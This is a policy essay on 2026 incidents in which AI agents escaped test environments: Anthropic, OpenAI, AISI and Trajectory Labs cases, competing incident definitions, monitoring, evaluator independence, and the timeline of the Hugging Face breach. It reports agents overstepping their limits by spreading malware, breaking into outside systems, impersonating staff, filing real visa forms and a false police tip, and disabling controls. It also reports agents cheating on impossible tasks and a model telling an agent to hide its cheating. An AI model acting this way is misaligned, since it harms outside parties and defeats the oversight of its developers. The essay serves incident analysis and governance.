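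The instructions probably made matters worse, because a model cannot take care around real systems if its operator has told it there are none. Gioino reports that Anthropic was also running the models without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. It had therefore lost one of its best chances to notice the problem. In one of these evaluations, a Claude Mythos 5 agent published a malicious software package in a public library. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour and that the agent went on to enter a security vendor's infrastructure.

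Anthropic's first review missed a fourth case, which the company disclosed on 9 September. In January 2026 it had given an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 a hacking exercise in a third party's test environment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) reports that the model made the exercise unsolvable by mistake and had no way to quit. It carried on and gained access to real systems. The designers seem to have assumed that every run would end in success or failure on the intended target. When they handed the exercise over to the people running it, somebody should have asked what would happen if a run could do neither. A simple remedy is to let the agent report that it is stuck, and then end the run.

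Cases at Google and Meta involved Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models. Any such arrangement has the same weak point as Anthropic's. The firm knows its machines, the developer knows its model, and each may assume the other has checked how the two connect. Their contract should name one person to confirm the whole setup before each run. Developers that use the same firm are also exposed to the same mistakes, so when one finds a fault, the others need to hear about it quickly. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, according to TechRadar. A tester can repeat a faulty setup many times in that period.

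Government testers have had the same trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models, reviewed 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from one agent's sustained activity between 25 and 28 July, so the difference between the models is less informative than it looks. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

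The attempt did no real-world harm. AISI has since investigated why the model behaved as it did, but it also insists that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026). That is the right standard for an organisation that exists to find out whether models misbehave, because a tester who relies on a model's good behaviour for containment has already assumed that it won't.

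### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Trajectory Labs, a small AI safety company, made that assumption in October 2026 while testing whether agents would take unauthorised actions when their task was impossible. Its researchers asked roughly 40 agents to find the official answers to problems that do not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Trajectory identifies the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, has not independently verified this.

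On 20 October the agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and private test records. Trajectory had not asked Epoch for permission. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch noticed the activity and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees. They also sent 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had planted, more than three every second. Trajectory found out by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

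Trajectory ran the experiment to see whether agents would overstep, so it had good reason to expect that some would. It treated Epoch's website as background, although Epoch was in effect a participant. A hospital review board would probably have asked who else the study might affect, and talking to Epoch beforehand would have served the same purpose.

The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site. Trajectory added a restriction, but the agents reached the real site again. Epoch then agreed to further experiments from 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access, and its decoy received more than 65,000 requests. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents accessed no private data in any of the three events.

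Trajectory also ran agents without network access, and in all three complete runs they disabled a mock control over the connection. These runs gave the researchers the kind of evidence they had wanted from the start, without touching anyone's website. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. It had kept testing for thirteen days after the first event. If a rule had required the experiment to stop after any contact with the live site until someone outside the project approved a restart, Trajectory would have had to suspend testing on 20 October, or on 23 October at the latest.

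Both organisations published accounts of the case on the same day in November. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, writes that Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. A company can decide in advance which deputy takes over the power to stop a test if a manager falls ill, and refuse to run tests while nobody holds that power.

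Epoch proposed three minimum standards for organisations that evaluate AI:

- informed consent before a test,
- active monitoring while it runs,
- full reporting afterwards.

Asking Epoch for consent on 20 October would have let it refuse or prepare, and live monitoring could have ended the episode within minutes. But the consent standard is difficult to apply to an agent with open internet access, because the tester cannot know whose systems it will reach. Epoch could agree to receive the agents, but not on behalf of anyone else whose systems they reached. Fully meeting the standard requires a closed network, or one that connects only to organisations that have agreed.

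Neely thinks each organisation behaved well because it knew the other would publish. That may be true of Epoch, which studies AI and noticed the agents while they were active. A small charity or shop would probably have seen heavy traffic on its website one afternoon and never known it had been part of an experiment.

### Monitoring after release

Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Isolation protects outsiders, but it can make a test less realistic. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently.

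Models sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in use. This suggests that a test can rank two models correctly but give a poor estimate of how often either will misbehave. A good estimate requires monitoring the system in use.

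*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes how far organisations are from monitoring deployed systems well. The report, written for NIST, draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists six things to monitor: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people use and understand it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. Participants agreed that monitoring was necessary, but they lacked tested methods and even common terms.

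Some gaps are technical. An organisation may struggle to detect drift, a gradual change in how well a system performs, or to piece together logs from several companies' computers. Deceptive behaviour is hard to identify because the evidence includes the system's own output. Other gaps are organisational. Companies share too little about their data, models and incidents, and cannot hire enough people who understand AI. Rao and colleagues also list incentives and culture among the obstacles, and leave open who should do the monitoring and how often.

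A cloud company can see every machine an AI agent rents, but only the customer knows whether anyone wanted the machines. If the agent's developer updates the underlying model, the customer and the cloud company might both fail to connect the update with a larger bill at the end of the month. The customer would have to report the bill, and the cloud company would have to compare it with the developer's log. Before release, the three need to agree on who monitors what, who can switch the agent off, and which changes call for a new test. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to carry conditions of this kind and to lapse automatically when the conditions no longer hold, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

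Commercial pressure also changes after a launch. A failed test before launch delays income the company hopes to earn, whereas switching off a launched system disrupts customers who depend on it, so the company will want more evidence before it acts. It can counter this by choosing the shutdown conditions before it has any customers.

### Outside testers and embedded evaluators

Developers run most of these checks on themselves. Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that outsiders cannot fully rely on laboratories' own accounts of how safe their models are. Chan doubted that the evaluations that laboratories publish before releasing a model represent how they have used it.

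Outside testers can help, but most work only with public information and products. Developers that give them more access usually do so under private contracts, and can influence the timing, the scope and what the testers publish. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make such differences visible. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception at the highest. The best outside assessments today reach only the first level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two.

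In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed his company to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could see things that a visiting tester misses, such as a run that a team abandoned or a model that employees use before its release. That depends on which systems and meetings evaluators can see, whether they can publish without permission, and whom they can call when a run goes wrong. A promise to embed evaluators does not settle these details. Neither company appears to have published its evaluators' terms or findings since.

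A recent example of such access followed the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI let three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, work on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of a company's own report rarely get such an assurance. But the investigators arrived after the damage, to study the agents' behaviour, and thezvi's *What Also Happened* calls the result "localized and incomplete". Permanent evaluators would have more time and could look at tests before they start.

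The company would still choose the evaluators, and it might pay them too. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and one who works beside the same engineers for a year may come to share their assumptions. There is good evidence that payment matters from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

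The experiment changed several things, so it does not prove that payment alone made the difference. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's tendencies, and so few people are qualified to measure those tendencies that assigning evaluators at random would be difficult. But even before the science improves, AI companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else pick the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues say the industry should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

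Publicly funded evaluators do not depend on fees, but they still need to be competent, as AISI's own incident showed. Embedded evaluators would also need some control over the tests they watch. At a minimum, a company could let them pause a run until a named executive has answered their objection in writing.

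## What counts as an incident, a near miss or a hazard

When a tester stops a run because an agent has accessed a system it should not, the company has to decide what to call the event. That choice affects who investigates, which other developers hear about it and whether the company must notify a government. At least five definitions could apply, and the same event often gets a different label depending on which one is used.

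### Five definitions and their conditions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published one of the broadest definitions of an AI incident in 2024. It covers any event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to a listed harm. These harms are injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment.

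The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, so no actual harm is needed. The word "circumstance" covers standing conditions, so a test machine left online can be a hazard before any agent uses the connection. A near miss is narrower, because something has already started to go wrong and luck or a safeguard stops it. If an agent finds the open connection and a monitor cuts off its access in time, the hazard has led to a near miss.

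The EU's AI Act uses a similar structure for a "serious incident" but sets the bar higher. An incident or malfunction must lead, again directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health,
- serious harm to property or the environment,
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights.

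The condition on rights does not include the word "serious". A near miss does not count as a serious incident, however bad the harm could have been.

California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" through four alternatives, and any one of them is enough:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
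- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, which the act defines by a threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion, comes true and does harm;
- a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Only the deception clause can apply without any harm. The deception must happen outside a test meant to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk.

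In the guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, a control incident requires significant uninstructed action but does not have to cause harm. According to National Law Review (2026), it can involve "one or more" agents, and the operator's policies or controls that they compromise can be "explicit or implicit". A control near-miss is an event that falls short of an incident but in which the risk of one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

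OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, contains the company's own definition of misalignment. The definition is broad, covering behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Any employee may flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They also decide whether to publish, so a case can meet the definition and remain private.

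| | Must harm have occurred? | Must an outsider be affected? | Is the AI the source or the target? | Do training and internal use count? | Do malicious prompts count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | No | Mainly source | Yes | Yes, if harm follows |
| OECD hazard | No | No | Mainly source | Yes | Yes |
| EU serious incident | Yes | No, but usually is | Mainly source | Doubtful before release | Yes, if harm follows |
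| California critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | No | Either | Yes | Doubtful for deception |
| US control incident | No | No | Source | Yes, its main concern | No |
| OpenAI misalignment | No | No, but it affects the review | Source | Yes | Doubtful |

### Whether harm must have occurred

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police through a website. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that the website's spam filter caught the tip, so it did not reach detectives. If the filter had let it through, officers might have spent days looking for a man who did not exist. The model's behavior would have been the same in both cases. If an event must cause harm to count as an incident, the developer's classification depends partly on a filter that the developer does not run.

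Differing definitions also make official counts of incidents hard to compare. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project, and the maintainer rejected it. Under the US guidance, this is very likely a completed control incident, because the agent had already crossed the boundary. Under the OECD's definitions, it looks like a hazard, because no harm followed.

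A large advantage of a harm condition is that outsiders can often check whether it has been met. Hospital staff know when a patient has been injured, whereas the limits that an agent broke may exist only in the developer's instructions. Defining incidents by those limits also gives companies an incentive to set fewer of them, because they would then have fewer incidents.

The US agencies reduce this problem by counting implicit limits. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* explains that the model's instructions in the Philadelphia case prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. If only written rules counted, Anthropic could say that the model had followed them. But any competent tester would have assumed that inventing evidence about a murder was not allowed. PJ Media quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model seemed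 to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That matters for how to retrain the model, but an event can be a control incident whether or not the model intended to mislead.

Whether an event is an incident or a near miss can also depend on when it stops. Mint notes that in one of the three intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July, an unreleased model stopped its attack when it identified the target as a real organisation. Anthropic saw this as encouraging. The event could have been a near miss if the model had stopped before it gained access, but it was an incident because the model had already entered somebody else's system.

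### Whether an outsider must be affected

None of the five definitions strictly requires harm to someone outside the developer, although the harms on the EU and California lists usually fall on outsiders. The US guidance is the clearest on this point. Hoefer observes that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's first six reports include a case that, as far as the published accounts show, affected nobody outside the company. According to CNA, an unreleased model in training passed on instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions and hide times it had cheated. A definition limited to outside effects would exclude this behaviour until an agent with the same tendency worked for a customer.

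The effect on outsiders still matters, because it determines whom the company has to tell. If an agent switches off monitoring on the company's own test machine, the company can investigate before deciding whether anyone else needs to know. But if an agent enters another firm's network, that firm needs to look for damage immediately.

### Whether the AI is the source or the target

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or the information on it is the target. An AI system can also be a target, for example when someone steals a model's weights or tampers with its training data, but in a control incident the AI system is the source of the incident.

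*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop in May, proposed one category for attacks on AI, where AI is the "object", and another for harm from its misuse or malfunction, where AI is the "subject". Under the working definitions, an attack counted if it "actually or imminently" put an AI system's security at risk, but misuse or malfunction counted only if it had caused harm. An agent that crossed a boundary without causing harm, and with no attacker involved, would have fallen outside both categories.

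By October, NIST and its partners had a category that did not require harm to have occurred. NIST's later plans also use looser wording. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible addition to NIST's general incident-response guidance. The addition would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that "may cause harm".

The same event is often a control incident for the developer and a cybersecurity incident for the victim, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar advises organisations in Hugging Face's position to treat and report such an event as an intrusion, whatever the developer calls it. This is sensible because the victim has to find any stolen passwords and altered files even if nobody told the agent to break in.

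*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) also includes the role of AI as a deceiver, which can help an attacker write more convincing fraudulent emails or help a defender run a decoy.

People who think only about targets can also miss a control incident. An agent may have a legitimate account and permission to use a tool, but only for some purposes. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If it places one, the security log shows an authorised account using an authorised tool. Somebody has to compare the log with the agent's assignment to see that anything went wrong.

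### Whether a malicious prompt counts

Suppose a customer of the hypothetical cloud company receives an email with a hidden instruction to rent 500 machines, and the agent reads it and obeys. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and the US agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The customer has a large bill, but this is not a control incident. It could have been one if the agent had rented the machines because it misjudged how much computing power a task needed.

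The exclusion makes sense if the purpose is to learn why agents depart from their instructions when nobody is attacking them. Preventing prompt injection requires better separation between the text an agent reads and the instructions it follows, which may not help with an agent that ignores its limits without being attacked. The Mitiga executive calls the exclusion a blind spot. That is a reasonable objection for customers, who suffer the same loss whether or not an attacker caused it and may never find out the cause. It is weaker as a criticism of the government as a whole, because prompt injection can still be a cybersecurity incident. Hoefer also notes that the White House's Super Intelligence Force is looking at jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to bypass its safeguards.

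When the bill arrives, nobody knows yet whether an attacker was involved, so the company has to record what the agent did and leave the cause undecided until someone has read the email.

The case in which a model told an agent to hide its cheating is harder to classify. The agent received an instruction that was hostile to the operator. If another model counts as an adversarial source, whatever the agent did next was "instructed" and falls outside the definition. It would be odd to exclude one of the clearest examples of agents undermining their developer's oversight. The definition covers "one or more" agents, so it is better to treat the two models as a group and check whether anyone outside it gave the order.

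### Whether training and internal use count

Most of the 2026 incidents happened before release, often with some safeguards switched off. The US guidance is mainly meant for these conditions. CISA says the guidance covers "pre-deployment, cutting edge" agents and other high-risk systems that are not public, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

European law is less clear. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that accidentally escapes from a closed test does not fit neatly into either category, because the developer planned a laboratory test but the agent acted in the real world. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that lawmakers explicitly include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and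 internal use.

Developers can reasonably reply that testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. If every red-team success counted as an incident, the most careful companies would have the worst records. California's deception clause avoids this by excluding tests meant to elicit deception. A more general rule would count an event as an incident when its effects extend beyond the test. Under that rule, Trajectory Labs' researchers obtained a result when their agents disabled a mock network control, but it was an incident when other agents probed Epoch's live website, even though Trajectory was studying exactly that kind of conduct.

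### The visa forms and the German wiki

Anthropic asked an unreleased research model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice form failed to open, or the model accidentally closed it, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. Mint reports that this happened several times in the same evaluation. The State Department counted 20 visa applications, 19 from August and one from May. PJ Media dates the August filings to 2025, though Hoefer's account suggests that all 20 came in 2026. A department spokesman said that staff did not process the applications because they were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

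The filings meet two of the conditions for a control incident, because nobody had instructed the model to leave the practice environment and doing so compromised a limit on the task. Whether the action was significant is disputed. Anthropic considered the effects of the cases it disclosed that day minimal, but The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes a White House statement that described them as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Hoefer thinks the visa case looks a lot like a control incident. He is probably right, because an action's significance should depend partly on what it reveals about the controls, and here the same failure recurred.

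The German case began in spring 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant wiki, a website that its users can edit. OpenAI knew about this but did not disclose it until Reuters reported the episode in early September. According to CNA, OpenAI then said it had stayed silent because the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI said it would develop criteria for unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach, and the September framework followed.

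The security argument depends entirely on the definition. An abandoned website may hold no secrets and have no visitors, but it still has an owner, and OpenAI's agents had no permission to use it. The argument from earlier reports is weaker. Similarity to a known case is a fair reason to publish a shorter account but a poor reason to treat the event as unimportant, because repetition suggests that the earlier fix failed or that there wasn't one.

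### Five cases tested against five definitions

The table below applies each definition even to conduct that predates it. It also applies OpenAI's test to other developers' systems, which OpenAI has no duty to report on. In the hypothetical medical case, a system suggests ten times the correct dose of a drug and a clinician notices before the patient takes any. In the hiring case, also hypothetical, a tool that selects candidates for interview favours men over equally qualified women.

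| Case | OECD | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | US control incident | OpenAI misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 visa applications | Doubtful; perhaps a hazard | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| German wiki | Doubtful | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Hugging Face breach | Probably an incident | Doubtful | No, according to state officials | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong dose, caught | Hazard | No | No | No | Doubtful |
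| Biased hiring tool | Incident | Probably | No | No | Doubtful |

The visa forms are a borderline case under the OECD's definitions because the list of harms does not clearly include wasting a consular officer's time. They would be a hazard if the same conduct could plausibly have hurt someone, for example if the model had completed an application in a real person's name. The wiki is also a borderline case because taking over a neglected website may not count as harm to property. The case for calling it an incident would be stronger if the owner had to pay someone to clean it up.

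The Hugging Face breach very probably harmed property in the OECD's sense, since a company that suffers an intrusion has to investigate it and repair the damage. The AI Act requires the harm to be serious, and people could disagree about whether this harm was. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities, but that doesn't show the breach met the Act's definition, since a cautious company may report an event that falls short of it. OpenAI also had a separate reason to notify them, because the EU's code of practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events that signatories should report.

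California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold. The alternatives based on harm did not apply because nobody died or was injured and the known losses were far below $1 billion. Whether the deception clause applied is less clear. Agents that get out of a test environment have defeated one of their developer's controls, but the clause also requires deception of the developer and a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that hacking another company to learn how a test works demonstrates such a risk. The officials' reading is still the more natural one, because the clause is about a model that deceives its own developer and the break-in targeted another company.

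The wrong dose is a near miss in the ordinary sense, and it is a hazard under the OECD's definition because a tired clinician might have missed it. It isn't a control incident, because the system was doing its assigned task, though badly. If an agent had sent the prescription to a pharmacy without permission, the US definition could apply even if the dose had been correct. Whether a plain mistake is misalignment in OpenAI's sense depends on how literally "intended goals" is read. Nobody intends a model to give the wrong dose, but the term isn't useful if it covers every error. A model that noticed its error and concealed it would be a clear case, and OpenAI's first reports include models that hid mistakes.

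The hiring tool is difficult for a different reason, which is that the incident is a pattern across many decisions rather than any single rejection. Suppose the tool has assessed 50 men and 50 women of similar ability, and has selected 15 of the men and 10 of the women. A fair tool that selected a quarter of all candidates would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 30 per cent of the time. Once the tool has selected 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, chance is no longer a believable explanation. A rejected candidate could not have detected this pattern from her own letter.

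The OECD's phrase "series of events" covers such a case well. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, also lists discrimination among unintentional AI incidents. The case probably counts under the EU definition, because discrimination in hiring breaches EU equality law, but someone must first establish that the tool caused it. It does not count as a control incident, because the tool never left its assigned task. Whether it meets OpenAI's test is unclear, because that depends on what the developer intended, and a developer that never considered fairness might have set no relevant constraint.

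A company that looks only for single dramatic events will miss this kind of harm. To catch it, a company has to choose a measure to track, such as the difference in selection rates, and decide in advance how large a gap will trigger an investigation.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Broad definitions help people learn because they include events that have not yet hurt anyone. Hoefer argues that a body of near-miss reports could show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm, none of which can be learned from a single accident.

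The definition also affects what a company finds, since people search for what they have decided to count. Anthropic began its wider review by looking for events about as severe as the intrusions it had disclosed in the summer, and found none. According to PJ Media's extract from the company's disclosure, it then lowered the threshold and looked for any case in which a model had interacted with real systems in unintended ways. Anthropic already had records of the visa applications, but the applications would not have counted as an incident under the original threshold.

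A broad definition adds noise. OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual cases and don't measure how often misalignment occurs. Readers tend to count reports anyway, so a company that looks harder will appear to have a worse problem. "Could plausibly lead to harm" is also a poor basis for a legal duty, because honest engineers can disagree about what is plausible and so can't be sure they have complied.

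With a narrow definition, a company knows clearly when it must act. The harm-based alternatives in California's definition refer to deaths, injuries and large losses, which are fairly easy to recognise. But if a law requires reports only after such harm occurs, companies file few reports while the problem is still easy to fix. GovAI uses the Hugging Face case to argue that mandatory regimes should include near misses.

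Much of the disagreement goes away if the company uses different thresholds for different purposes. FMF's separation of sharing from formal reporting points the same way. The hypothetical cloud company could set its thresholds like this:

| Purpose | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal log | The agent attempts anything outside its task, even if a control stops it | It tries to rent 60 machines when the customer allows 50, and the spending cap refuses |
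| Sharing with other developers | A control fails, and the cause may exist elsewhere | A fault in widely used software lets a test agent exceed its cap |
| Legal notice | The event meets a definition in law | The agent shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient suffers serious harm |

Separating log entries from formal reports keeps the workload manageable. Suppose customers run 200,000 sessions a month and the company's monitor flags 1 in 500, creating 400 log entries. An analyst who spends 15 minutes on each would need 100 hours, less than one full-time job. If each entry instead required a formal report that took two working days, the company would need about 40 people to write them, and managers would soon look for reasons to flag fewer sessions.

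Setting separate thresholds does not settle whether near misses should ever trigger a legal duty to report. A workable compromise would be to require notice of a few observable precursors, without asking anyone to estimate how much harm might have followed. A good candidate would be an agent gaining access to an outside organisation's system without permission. This criterion would have covered the Hugging Face case, and an auditor could check it from the logs. It would not cover the wrong dose or the biased hiring tool, which need their own thresholds.

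The internal log works best if each entry records facts before anyone chooses a label. Eurasia Review proposes a structured record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the organisation contained the event and what effects followed. A lawyer can later check the entry against California's definition, and an engineer can compare it with other failures of the same control. The company should also keep the original label when someone changes it. Someone outside the project should approve any downgrade, because the team whose agent took over a website, for example, is the most likely to conclude that nobody was using the site.

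## How a company finds, investigates and corrects incidents

An incident log helps only if somebody acts on the entries. At the hypothetical cloud company, the AI agent is allowed to rent at most 50 machines for a particular customer. One Monday the customer calls to complain about a bill for 340 machines. The table lists the steps from that call to a change in how the company works.

| Step | What the company does | When |
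|---|---|---|
| Detection | A customer reports the bill, because the company's own monitor raised no alert | Monday, 09:10 |
| Flagging | The support clerk tells the incident team directly, without asking her manager | 09:20 |
| Triage | The duty officer rates the event severe, since a control failed and other customers may have the same problem | 09:40 |
| Containment | He pauses every agent with the same access | 09:50 |
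| Preserving evidence | An engineer copies the logs and settings before anyone repairs anything | 10:30 |
| Root-cause analysis | Two people from outside the product team interview staff and test explanations | Days 2 to 10 |
| Corrective action | Each change gets an owner and a due date | Day 11 |
| Check | An auditor recreates the failure to see whether the change stops it | Day 25 |

These steps can conflict. The quickest way to contain a fault is often to wipe the affected machines and start again, but this also destroys the evidence. The duty officer also has to rate the event's severity before anyone understands it, so the rating should assume the worst plausible explanation and be lowered later if possible.

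### Root causes

A root-cause analysis investigates both the immediate failure and the conditions that allowed it. By Monday afternoon the cloud company knows that an engineer opened a new data centre without switching on the spending cap there. It could retrain him and close the case. It could also blame the model, which rented far more machines than the job needed, and train it to spend less.

Both explanations are true, but acting on either would leave the cap missing from the next data centre, so the investigators keep asking why. The engineer followed a checklist that his colleagues wrote before the cap existed, and nobody is responsible for updating it. The builders had tested the cap only in the old data centre. The monitor took its limits from the same settings as the cap, so it failed in the same place. The engineer is not reckless by James Reason's test, because another competent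 person with that checklist would probably have done the same.

Toyota made this kind of repeated questioning famous. But it tends to produce a single chain of causes, and a second investigator may find a different one. This incident happened only because the checklist, the test and the monitor all failed, so the company has three things to correct.

Hospitals have used root-cause analysis since the 1990s, with mixed results. Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 analyses conducted over eight years at one US academic medical institution. The most common remedies were training, changes in procedure and reminders of policy, and the same kinds of event kept recurring. The cloud company would do better to make its software refuse to open any data centre that has no cap. It gives the head of infrastructure 14 days to build this check. The auditor then tests it by trying to open a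 dummy data centre without a cap.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had to contain its agents twice in July 2026, and the first attempt failed. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the problems came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were getting out. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

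| 2026 | Sign | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses the store as a message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team | Leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | Alert about activity inside the research network | On-call responders, who traced it to ExploitGym and recognised a message board | They advised that the run need not stop |
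| 4–5 July | The store crashes, and agents turn out to have administrator rights over it | Incident responders | They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked whether its own data were safe |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual activity linked to the store | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The response on 5 July was competent as security work. Staff took the store offline, saved a copy of its contents, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. The next day they told the store's maker about the flaw. Although responders had recognised a message board eight days earlier, the leaders in charge did not know about this one. The team fixed the flaw but did not find out why so many agents had been looking for one.

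The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents reached the internet through it by a different route, and they had a new message board the same day. If someone had tried to reach the internet through the rebuilt store before testing resumed, they might have found that route first.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and credits AI-assisted monitoring with spotting it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. They first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used a model on their own computers, and they advise other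 companies to have one ready before an incident. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced its part the next day.

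Containment took longer. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but they later found another version in light use and shut it down on 29 July. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data.

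### What OpenAI, METR and Redwood each examined

OpenAI investigated the whole sequence and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its key findings. METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

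Four of their seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and how they reasoned. The other three were whether the agents hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. In the web version of the report, Redwood Research attributes about 95 per cent of the agents to the research model and 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test itself contributed to the incident. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to break in the prescribed way, and agents given impossible tasks tend to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI found the same pattern in its own records. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

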